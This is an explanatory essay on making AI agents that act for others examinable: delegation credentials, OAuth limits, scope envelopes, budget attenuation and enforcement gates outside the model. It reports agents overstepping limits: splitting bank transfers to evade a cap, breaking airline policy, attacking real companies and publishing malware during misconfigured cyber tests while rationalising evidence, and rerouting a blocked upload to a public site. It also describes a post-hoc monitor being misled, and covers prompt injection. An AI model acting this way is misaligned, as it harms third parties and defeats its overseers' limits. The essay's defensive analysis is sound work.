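# Will institutions require AI agents that act for others to be open to examination?

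## What an examinable AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts. For example, it can open a shop's website, log in and pay for a shirt, whereas a chatbot would only produce text about shirts. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When an agent buys the wrong thing or moves money it shouldn't have, someone outside the conversation, such as a bank, retailer or regulator, has to work out what the principal had allowed. Examinable execution means running an agent so that others can establish who authorised each action, within what limits, under which rules and with what result, and can stop the agent. The phrase describes a set of controls and is not an established legal term.

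A hypothetical dispute shows why the bundle is hard to assemble. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to make the purchase. The agent picks out a suitable shirt and orders it anyway. When the user challenges the charge, the retailer produces an order from the user's account, the agent's provider produces the instruction not to buy, and the payment service produces the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task, so they don't establish whether the user authorised it.

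Many websites use OAuth, a standard protocol that lets a user give an application access to an account without handing over the password. The application receives an access token based on an approval that may be weeks old. The user may tell an AI agent today only to search, but the token still permits checkout. That restriction is stored only in the agent provider's systems, so if the agent tries to buy something, the retailer sees a valid token and completes the sale.

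Delegated authority is the right to act that a principal has given an agent, as distinct from what the agent is technically able to do. The shirt agent was able to buy but had no authority to. A mandate is the record of the goal, limits, duration and conditions that the principal authorised. Its scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. For the shirt, Luitel suggests fifteen minutes of searching, with no purchase and no passing of purchasing power to another agent. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an identity-standards group, Bucci and Lu describe how a credential can show that an agent may perform a class of actions but leave out the purposes and conditions of the original grant. The agent can then stay within its technical permissions and still depart from what the principal meant.

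### The five demands

Clear authority means that an outsider can find out which principal authorized an agent to take a particular action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do. In the shirt case, authentication worked, but the retailer lacked a signed record linking the account, the agent and the task. Engineers propose delegation credentials to provide that record.

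Bounded scope means that the mandate has limits that someone other than the principal can read, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted sites, or an expiry time. These limits must still apply when one agent hands work to another. Attenuation is the rule that authority narrows each time an agent passes it on, so no recipient holds more than the giver.

Even a clear limit can't be enforced without an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software checks a proposed action against the rules and allows or refuses it. Bucci and Lu say a common source of failure is assuming that a system configured with rules will automatically enforce them. They also want the check to fail closed, meaning that the action does not go ahead if the authorisation service is down.

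An agent's actions are visible when there is a record of what it did, under whose authority, under which rule and with what outcome. Luitel proposes attaching one task reference to every request, so that the same reference appears in the files of the retailer, the payment service and the provider. Each would keep a tamper-evident log, meaning one in which later changes can be detected. The reference would let an investigator match the files but would not grant any authority.

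Interruptibility means that an authorised party can halt an agent during a task and leave matters in a known state. Revocation, by contrast, withdraws authority or credentials already granted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) makes a related distinction between ending a mandate, which removes the agent's right to act for the principal, and shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. Different parties can hold these two powers, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. A stop button matters more for tasks that run for hours, and it probably wouldn't have helped the shirt buyer, since a checkout finishes before anyone looks.

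*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance layer for companies, has a similar list, with escalation paths and rollback added. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes five conditions under which delegation to an AI agent is legitimate: authorization, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability, and the preservation of practical human capacities. The first three correspond fairly closely to clear authority, bounded scope and visible action. Enforcement is not a separate condition, but the suggested indicators include spending limits and domain restrictions.

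Contestability includes interruption, but it also requires that a user can challenge or reverse an action afterwards, through rollback, appeal or human review. The five demands leave this out. The shirt buyer mainly wants the money back, but an agent could meet all five while its provider offered no refund and no one to complain to.

Mateescu's last condition concerns whether users remain able to supervise what they delegate, an ability they may lose if they delegate constantly in the background. The evidence for this is thin so far. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that found heavier use of AI tools associated with weaker critical thinking, but concedes that it did not study delegation to agents. The association also cannot show which of the two influences the other. This condition is also worth keeping separate because an examiner cannot learn from reading a log or testing an enforcement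 point whether the user still understands the task.

### Why examine the execution as well as the model

Most safety tests ask a model questions and grade its answers. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether models that answer safely also act safely. They built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting payments to get around the limit. They then gave the same models the same requests with and without a working transfer tool. In their printed example, a model is asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. It refuses and cites the limit when it has no tool, but makes two transfers of $1,000 when it has the tool and nothing blocks the transfer.

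With tools, Llama 3.1 attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 85% of the cases that presented it as an internal adjustment and 12% of those that presented it as an emergency. Mistral 7B had no violations on plain requests but violated the rule in 76% of the "internal adjustment" cases. These are old models tested on a single simulated task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The abstract also reports perfect compliance in the text-only baseline, but the results show Mistral giving rule-breaking advice in 18% of the prompts in two categories. Still, these limitations don't easily explain the printed example, in which the model could state the rule it went on to break.

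Newer models give a more mixed picture. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models, both bare and inside three scaffolds (the software that feeds a model its inputs and acts on its outputs). Across 60,112 scored evaluations, two of the scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate calls to the model, lowered them by 7.3 points, but part of that drop was an artefact of measurement, because the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Scores for individual models sometimes moved much more, and in opposite directions. On the same test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. None of the benchmarks gave a model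 money or credentials, so the results don't measure how often agents overstep a mandate. They do show that a bare model's score is a poor guide to a particular product built on it.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark paper, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness (another word for scaffold) in a particular environment. Inputs also matter. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model asked how it would respond to a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to defeat its training, responds differently when it actually receives one.

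*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues the most extreme version of this position. It holds that the authority a principal has granted is absent from the text the model reads, so no amount of training can make the model stay within it, and the check has to sit at a boundary outside the model. The shirt case does not quite fit, because the instruction not to buy was in the agent's input and the agent bought the shirt anyway. But the practical conclusion still holds. The checkout did not have the limit, and a check there would have caught the purchase whether or not the limit was in the agent's input.

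An examiner needs to know about the agent's whole run. *Proof of Execution* (2026) lists the questions to answer, which are whether each step was authorised, whether the system stayed within policy, whether lasting changes match permitted actions, and whether anyone can reconstruct the sequence. There is some precedent for this approach. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) observes that human institutions have governed powerful actors by demanding independently attested evidence at the point of a consequential action, without monitoring their reasoning. The examples are clinical prescribing and software deployment, a narrow base for a claim about institutions in general. The approach is attractive because an examiner would not need to examine the model's reasoning.

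### What agency law contributes

Lawyers and economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Kolt (2026) applies their work to AI in *Governing AI Agents*, but cautions that it is only a way of thinking about the subject. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American account of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user that cannot "at present" be an agent in the legal sense.

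Kolt begins with information asymmetry. An agent often has information that its principal lacks, and the principal may struggle to judge the agent's abilities beforehand or its work afterwards. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal material facts. That duty is hard to apply to software because scientists have not settled what an AI agent can be said to know.

Discretion is even harder, because no instruction is complete. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, customers or sales methods. A human agent is legally expected to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and sometimes to go back and ask. Bounding an agent's scope can reduce this discretion, but there would be little point in delegating to an agent that had none.

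Loyalty is the duty to act for the principal's benefit. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate worry is that for-profit companies build them, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information for marketing or for training new models. The five demands are weakest on loyalty. An agent that stays within its budget and keeps immaculate logs could meet all five and still steer every purchase towards its maker's commercial partner.

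The usual ways of managing human agents work poorly on AI agents. Bonuses and penalties rely on self-interest, which an AI agent may not have, and building it in would recreate the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to manage. Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with people it is motivation. The bank experiment doesn't fit this claim well, because the model had stated the limit correctly. Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can operate at great speed and scale, can act in ways no supervisor would expect, and are designed to outperform the people asked to check them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they share the same weaknesses. Monitoring also identifies problems without preventing them.

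Kolt concedes that software has one advantage over staff, in that developers can make it record its activities automatically and in detail. If agents are difficult to watch live but easy to record, it makes sense to set limits before they act and use the records as evidence afterwards. Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, reaches a similar view from the manager's side, arguing that organisations have to impose external boundaries on agents because agents lack the implicit constraints that human staff bring to work.

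### Who might require it, and how strongly

Three kinds of institution can make these demands: regulators, enterprises that deploy agents or deal with them, and operators of infrastructure that agents have to use, such as payment networks, websites and utilities. For these institutions, "require" can mean four different things.

A statute or rule binds everyone it covers. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight in certain contexts, as Kolt notes. A bill such as the AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, has no legal force until it passes.

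A supervisory expectation is what a regulator tells firms it will look for under existing rules. For example, according to *Proof of Execution*, the 2026 oversight report of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, sets out considerations on supervision, recordkeeping and testing for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Such statements can be backed by penalties. The British consumer organisation Which? reports that the Competition and Markets Authority considers a retailer responsible for its AI agent even if a third party designed it, and breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

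A contract term binds only those who sign it, and what it says depends on their bargaining power. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, large merchants can shift the risk of disputed agent purchases onto the payment platform, but smaller ones probably cannot. Card-network rules already shift losses between parties. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a card issuer may pass a disputed charge back towards the merchant unless the merchant can show proper authorisation, and asks how a merchant could show this when an agent started the payment.

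Enterprises also set terms for their own agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written authorisation profile for each deployment, meant to make delegated action "auditable, enforceable and reviewable". *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) predicts that financial institutions will delegate only as much as they can verify and defend, however capable agents become. It calls this limit an "authority ceiling". For instance, a bank that cannot trust an agent's explanations of money-laundering alerts can require a person to approve each closure.

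A technical condition of access works without a court or a signed contract, because the system refuses any agent that doesn't present the required information. A retailer could decline every agent purchase that lacks a signed record permitting it, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to standardise such records. Such a condition would have stopped the shirt order at checkout, even if the agent's provider had no contract with the retailer and no regulator oversaw it.

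## Proving who authorised the agent

A retailer that wants a signed record before it sells to an agent needs auditability as well as authentication and authorisation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* defines auditability as the ability of all parties to inspect the claims and credentials and check that nobody has altered them.

A system can get one of these right and the others wrong. In the shirt case, the retailer authenticated the right account, but the user had never authorised the purchase. If the user had approved it in a chat with the agent, the approval would have been genuine but hard to audit, because the agent's provider would hold the only copy and could edit it.

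### From sign-in to purchase

Suppose a traveller wants an AI agent to book a flight for less than $400. She signs in to an identity provider, such as an employer's login system, which confirms users' identities to other services. She then approves what the agent may do, and the provider issues a delegation credential, a small data file that lists the traveller, the agent, the permissions and an expiry time. The provider signs the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

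The agent presents the credential to the airline. Before selling a ticket, the airline's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from an issuer the airline trusts, that the credential has not expired, and that nobody has revoked it. It also has to check that the booking falls within the permissions and that the agent presenting the credential is the one named in it.

If all of that succeeds, the airline knows that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* argues that the mechanism can be much like the one that already lets a calendar application read a user's appointments. But the proof is only as reliable as the person's sign-in. The paper allows the delegator's identity to rest on an email account, a staff account or a more robust digital identity,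 and signing in with an email account mostly proves that someone has access to the mailbox.

### What an access token leaves out

The calendar application probably uses OAuth, with a login page where the user approves broad permissions such as "read calendar" or "place orders". The application then attaches an access token to every request, and the service checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and which permissions it carries.

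Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that bearer tokens do not prove identity. Neither do static API keys, the fixed strings that programs use as passwords. People often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs.

So a valid token is weak evidence about both today's task and which program is using the token. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an extension to OAuth, is a decent remedy for token theft. The application signs each request with a private key, and the token works only with that key. This would not have helped the shirt buyer, because the agent that placed the order was the token's rightful holder.

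Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, comes closer by letting an application request permission as narrow as one payment to one merchant up to a set amount. A token issued for the shirt task could have covered searching only, and the retailer would then have refused the checkout. Existing standards can therefore express authority for a single task, but someone has to issue a new, narrow token each time, and NIST observes that giving an agent a long-lived one is often the fastest way to get it working.

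Many users skip delegation and give the agent their own password, or run it on a laptop under their own account. The service may then have no way to tell that an agent, rather than the user, acted. This undermines non-repudiation, which means that a party can't credibly deny a recorded action. NIST considers non-repudiation especially important for payments and health information, but concedes in its post that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

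### Tying user, agent and permission together

In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposed binding three credentials together. The user's identity credential builds on OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that lets a service identify who has signed in. The agent's identity credential contains its unique identifier and properties, including its limitations. The delegation credential links the two and specifies the agent's permissions and the contexts in which they apply. Because the delegation credential names both the user and the agent, a thief can't take it from one agent and attach it to another.

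Although the user answers for the purchase, the agent's own credential is useful because it can list the agent's limitations. In the paper's medical example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The patient's file includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

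Agents also need to check whom they are dealing with. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim. If only one side proves its identity, an impostor can pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

A signature can't prove that the description of an agent is true. If a vendor certifies that its agent reads only text and later swaps the model, the old credential will still pass verification. Showing which software is running requires a separate technique, attestation.

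No single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026). Many components are available, though. Companies can use a framework called SPIFFE to give each running program its own identity. Since 30 April 2026, the identity company Okta has also offered them a product that manages agents alongside staff accounts and searches for unregistered agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, issued guidance in March, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, the alliance behind passkeys, among the organisations building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval.

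Most of this is further along for enterprises than for consumers. A company can issue and withdraw its own agents' identities, but a shop has little or no control over the identity of a stranger's agent. FIDO is working on authenticators that would tie an agent to its user, which NIST describes as still in early phases. A draft submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, argues that protocols designed for human users cannot establish which agent acted, whether it had authority, or whether outsiders can verify the evidence. The draft is a proposal and has no standing as a standard.

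### When one agent engages another

Suppose the traveller's assistant, agent A, asks agent B, a flight specialist run by another company, to buy a ticket from the airline. If B uses A's token, the airline's records show only A. If B presents only its own credential, the airline knows who B is but has no reason to let B buy a ticket for the traveller.

The airline needs both the credential in which the traveller authorised A and a second, signed by A, that passes some of that authority to B. Its software checks each credential's signature, expiry time and revocation record, and confirms that A gave B no more authority than A had. It also requires B to prove that it has the key named in the credential A signed.

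Since 2020, OAuth has had an extension, Token Exchange, that can record such chains. A token can name the program now acting and, nested inside, the ones that acted before it. But under the specification, services must treat the earlier actors as information only and leave them out of access decisions. The airline could see that A stood between the traveller and B, but the standard has no rule for judging whether A was entitled to bring B in. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the context of the original authorisation through the whole series of calls. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns customers to "expect to pioneer" if they rely on deep chains of agents, which it says NIST treats as an open question.

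*Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) argues against forbidding A from passing on any of its authority, although a ban would be simpler. A related draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp), explains that a delegate who cannot hand over a limited part of its authority tends to share the whole credential. B then has more power than it needs, and the airline can't see that B is involved because the log shows only A. The draft calls such an unrecorded helper a "shadow delegate". It can't do more than A could, but the traveller never agreed to its involvement.

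Signing every link is still not enough if the request isn't tied to the permissions. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request as two separate documents. An attacker took valid permissions and attached a different request to them. The designers fixed this by putting one signature over both. In the flight example, a single signature from B would have to cover both the chain of credentials and the particular booking.

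### How valid authority goes wrong

Bucci and colleagues sort failures of delegated authority into five kinds. They assume that nobody has broken in and that the infrastructure works as designed, so these failures occur even though every check passes.

An agent may be given too much authority. The traveller might give A general use of a card when it only needs to pay one fare. Separate permissions can also combine to allow something nobody approved. For instance, permission to read a calendar and permission to send email are each fairly harmless on their own, but an agent with both can email the traveller's movements to a stranger.

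When authority is not properly attested, no verifiable record connects what the traveller approved with what B did. The approval and the booking are often stored in different organisations' systems. B may also have been a temporary process whose part of the record was lost when it shut down after the purchase.

The airline does not properly enforce authority if it checks it when B opens a session and never again, however many bookings follow. Authentication can fail, for example when a key is stolen, but the draft focuses more on services that treat a successful identity check as proof of continuing authority. B may still be who it claims to be after it has lost the authority to buy anything.

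The remaining failure is misinterpretation. B buys a $390 fare, which is within budget but includes a fourteen-hour overnight layover. The instruction was valid and B carried it out correctly and with authority, but the traveller is angry. Credentials are little use here because they usually omit the purpose of the grant, so the airline has nothing to compare the purchase with. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes binding an agent's permissions to an intent that a human has declared. That could catch a purchase made for the wrong purpose, but it would catch the long layover only if the traveller had said to avoid one.

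All five problems get worse with a delay between authorisation and action. Suppose the traveller authorises the booking on Monday for a conference, the organisers cancel the conference on Wednesday, and B buys the ticket on Thursday. The signatures are valid, the credentials last another day, and nobody has revoked them. Security engineers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". The draft applies the idea to authority, which may exist when the provider issues the credential but be gone when the agent acts. Short expiry times reduce the gap but do not eliminate it. Revocation helps if someone remembers to do it, but it can still come too late to stop a purchase already under way.

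The draft's most unusual proposal is that standards bodies define a "subject agency state", a signal of whether the person at the start of the chain can still authorise, redirect, revoke or validate the action at the moment it happens. A traveller who is unconscious in hospital can't revoke anything, and no existing check would detect that. The gap is real, but the proposal is hard to turn into a working control because someone would have to detect the loss of capacity and report it to every service concerned. Many delegations are also meant to continue while the principal is unavailable, as when people leave agents working overnight.

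Asking the user again before each action would solve much of the timing problem if users read the questions. But an agent that asks too often is likely to train its user to approve without reading, which NIST compares to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Some protocols also let an agent request information mid-task, and the agent may use this to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. Bucci and colleagues recommend matching the check to the consequences of the action, so the airline would want fresh approval for the purchase but not for the search.

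### The American standards project

The main official US effort on this problem is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with industry to build demonstrations of security practice. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to software agents, particularly AI agents. The paper was published on 5 February 2026 and was open for comment until 2 April.

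Much of the paper consists of questions. NIST asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, how a company might identify them, what metadata an agent's identity needs and how existing standards would have to change. It also asked about auditing, non-repudiation and controls against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

The project does not cover the shirt shop's problem. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources or manage their access, though later rounds may. Starting with a company's own agents is sensible, because the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. But a retailer, airline or bank that serves the public deals mostly with agents that other people run.

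The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One, from a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented. SpruceID, a digital-identity company, suggested that an agent needing more authority should send a self-contained request that a person can review later without having followed the whole task.

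NIST's August post drew on these comments. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October Booth (2026) and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in NIST's series on agent identity. Companies are not required to follow the advice in the series.

The August recommendations would help a fair amount with the flight booking. Giving every agent its own identifier would let the airline distinguish A from B. If tokens expired quickly and worked only at one service with the right key, a stolen copy would be nearly useless. Passing the original context along the chain would show the airline that the traveller had authorised a purchase under $400. But the airline still wouldn't know that the conference was off, or whether to believe a credential from B's operator, a company it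 may never have heard of. Deciding whether to believe the credential requires an agreement about which issuers to trust, which better cryptography can't provide.

### Does an agent's identity become a tracking device?

If every agent carries a permanent identifier linked to a real person, the shops, airlines and clinics it visits can pool their records and build a detailed picture of that person's life. Sharing a password with an agent is bad security, but it doesn't create a new identifier that follows someone everywhere. Governments also have an interest in identifying agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said the US government lacks a unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents. Cossa was describing a gap within government, which is very different from a compulsory identifier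 for every shopper's assistant, but a more unified identity system is easier to use for tracking.

The designs don't require a universal identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests giving an assistant separate credentials for separate contexts, such as one for work and another for personal errands. A service could then reject an attempt to use work documents to fill in a personal form. If the credentials also carried different identifiers, two services could not match them just by comparing identifiers. Bucci and colleagues likewise write that identity "need not be universal". They care about tracing an action to the person or institution behind it, because nobody can usefully punish an agent. An agent's identifier could therefore last for only one task, as long as someone could still find the principal in a dispute.

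This lowers the risk, but the identity provider still knows which credentials belong to the same person. It may also learn which services the agent uses, if each service contacts the provider to check whether a credential is still valid. A service can avoid that by downloading a general list of revoked credentials, though the list may be slightly out of date. The proposed signal of whether a person can still supervise an agent would be worse for privacy, since an airline could learn from it that a customer is in hospital.

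Separate credentials also weaken security, because somebody must see all of an agent's permissions together to catch it combining several harmless ones into a dangerous one. But keeping the permissions apart protects the user from tracking. A reasonable compromise is to let the amount of identification depend on the transaction. A shop selling a $30 shirt needs evidence that the account holder approved the purchase and a way to pursue a dispute, and neither requires a lifelong identifier for the agent. A bank already knows its customer's name, so a delegation credential mainly shows that an agent is acting and what that agent may do.

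## Setting limits and checking actions against them

A credential can carry a limit such as "one flight, under $400", but somebody has to write it in terms software can test, and other software has to test each action before it happens. Besides the actions, resources, amounts and times in its scope, a mandate can set conditions that must hold when the agent acts, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", two examples from Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026). Ibrahim and Li consider it more practical to limit resources than to list every allowed action, because agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. For example, a company might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, and leave the editing steps to the agent.

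### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, work through the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." An agent could stay within budget and still rebook the wrong traveller, rely on last year's travel policy or buy a ticket before anyone approved it. To cover such cases they define a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs to the envelope only if it passes four yes-or-no tests, which logicians call predicates:

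$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

$A$ is everything the agent could do, and $\land$ means "and", so an action that fails any one test is outside the set. The meaning test, $\sigma$, checks that the traveller and trip are right and that the flight arrives before the meeting. The evidence test, $\epsilon$, checks, for example, that the agent used the current travel policy and airline data less than fifteen minutes old. The procedure test, $\pi$, covers the approved steps and a way to release a held fare. The institutional rules, $\iota$, require a domestic trip in the same cabin for at most $200 more than the old fare.

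The agent acts within the envelope, asks for approval at its boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. In the example, it may hold a fare and draft a notification, but it can't buy the ticket or change an international itinerary without approval.

Software can check a $200 cap exactly, but it often has to guess whether it has understood the request. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a probabilistic form, in which an action $a$ is inside the envelope if

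$$\Pr[\sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)] \geq \alpha(R(a))$$

$R(a)$ is the severity of the action and $\alpha$ is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. A company might accept 90% confidence for a fare hold that it can release and demand 99% for a non-refundable ticket. The required confidence applies to all four tests together, which is stricter than applying it to each test separately. If each test had an independent 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 81%, below the 90% required for the fare hold.

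The weak point is the source of the probability. If the agent's own model estimates it, overconfidence makes the envelope wider. It seems safer to keep limits that software can check exactly, such as the $200 cap, out of the estimate. Also, an examiner can use the envelope only to check whether an action fits the institution's rules, which may be bad.

### Combining permissions

Several parties usually have something to say about what an agent may do. The effective permission is the intersection of what each allows:

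$$\text{effective} = \text{user} \cap \text{agent} \cap \text{task} \cap \text{policy}$$

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare March's invoices with the supplier contracts. The employee may read invoices and contracts, approve payments and send email. The agent is configured to read these documents and send email, but not to approve payments. The task requires only reading, and company policy bars agents from contracts marked confidential. Together, these limits allow the agent only to read March's invoices and the supplier contracts not marked confidential.

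Leaving out any of the four would allow actions that should be blocked. If the system checked only the employee's rights, the agent could approve payments. If it checked only the agent's rights, someone with few rights could use a powerful agent to read files they can't open themselves. Ibrahim and Li therefore require every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits.

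### Dividing a $500 mandate

Suppose a user lets an agent spend $500 on a trip. The agent gives $200 to a sub-agent that books hotels and $250 to another that books trains, and keeps the remaining $50. Together, the three can't spend more than $500, however badly they behave.

If both sub-agents inherit the $500 limit, the three agents can together spend $1,500 of the user's money without any of them exceeding its limit. This also follows the basic rule of attenuation, because neither sub-agent receives a higher limit than the agent that delegated to it has.

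Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, close this gap by treating a budget as something that agents can divide but not copy. If $B$ is what the parent has left, $b_0$ is what it keeps and $b_j$ is what it gives to sub-agent $j$, then

$$b_0 + \sum_j b_j \leq B$$

The same inequality applies whenever a sub-agent engages another, so no branch can spend more than it was allotted. If two sub-agents request funds at the same instant, the system may show $500 available to both, so it has to finish reserving one share before it answers the next request. One company can keep such a running total fairly easily, but it is much harder when the sub-agents belong to different companies and pay from different accounts. In that case, a prepaid card with $500 on it is crude but may be the best solution.

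### Why a written instruction is not enforcement

A model proposes an action, such as a $390 payment to an airline, as text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, explain that the harness turns the model's output into actions and can include approval checkpoints. An enforcement point can be in the harness or with whoever runs the tool, and it can allow the action, refuse it, or refer it to a person.

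Many developers instead write the policy into the model's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. If the model ignores or misreads the policy, the tool runs anyway. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They gave an open model with 26 billion parameters an airline's policy, and 66.3% of its calls that changed a record broke a rule. Their compiler, NOMOS, then turned the policy document into rules for a gate outside the model, and the share fell to 2.6%. On the retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6% with the gate, perhaps because a refusal names the broken rule and the agent can try something else.

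The 66.3% figure is based on reading the airline's confirmation rule as requiring a separate "yes" from the customer for every change. If one "yes" can cover a batch of announced changes, the figure is 36.8%. A stronger model would presumably also break fewer rules, but even the lower figure is bad for an agent that had been given the policy.

The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, not the model's claims. An attacker's hidden text may lead the model to treat a transfer as approved, but the gate checks for the user's approval and finds none.

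### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor.

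In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for installing Python software, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

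The phrase "no internet access" was a false description of the models' environment, not a rule against going online. The prompts also never stated which systems were in scope, so the models had no enforced boundary and only a weak written one.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had some reason to think that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it partly withdrew that account. It had found that Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that the internet was real but kept interpreting that evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When investigators reran the model from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the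 attack. A clearly written scope would therefore probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. Cutting the internet connection would have worked whatever either model believed, and Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. That failure is a good argument for the NOMOS rule of ignoring what the agent claims.

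Isolation isn't always an option, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. An agent that needs the internet for its job needs limits on what it can do there.

### Every route has to pass the check

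An old security principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access. Agents make it harder to satisfy because they look for other ways to finish a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to do this after a user denies permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it, but a check on the internal drive alone would not have.

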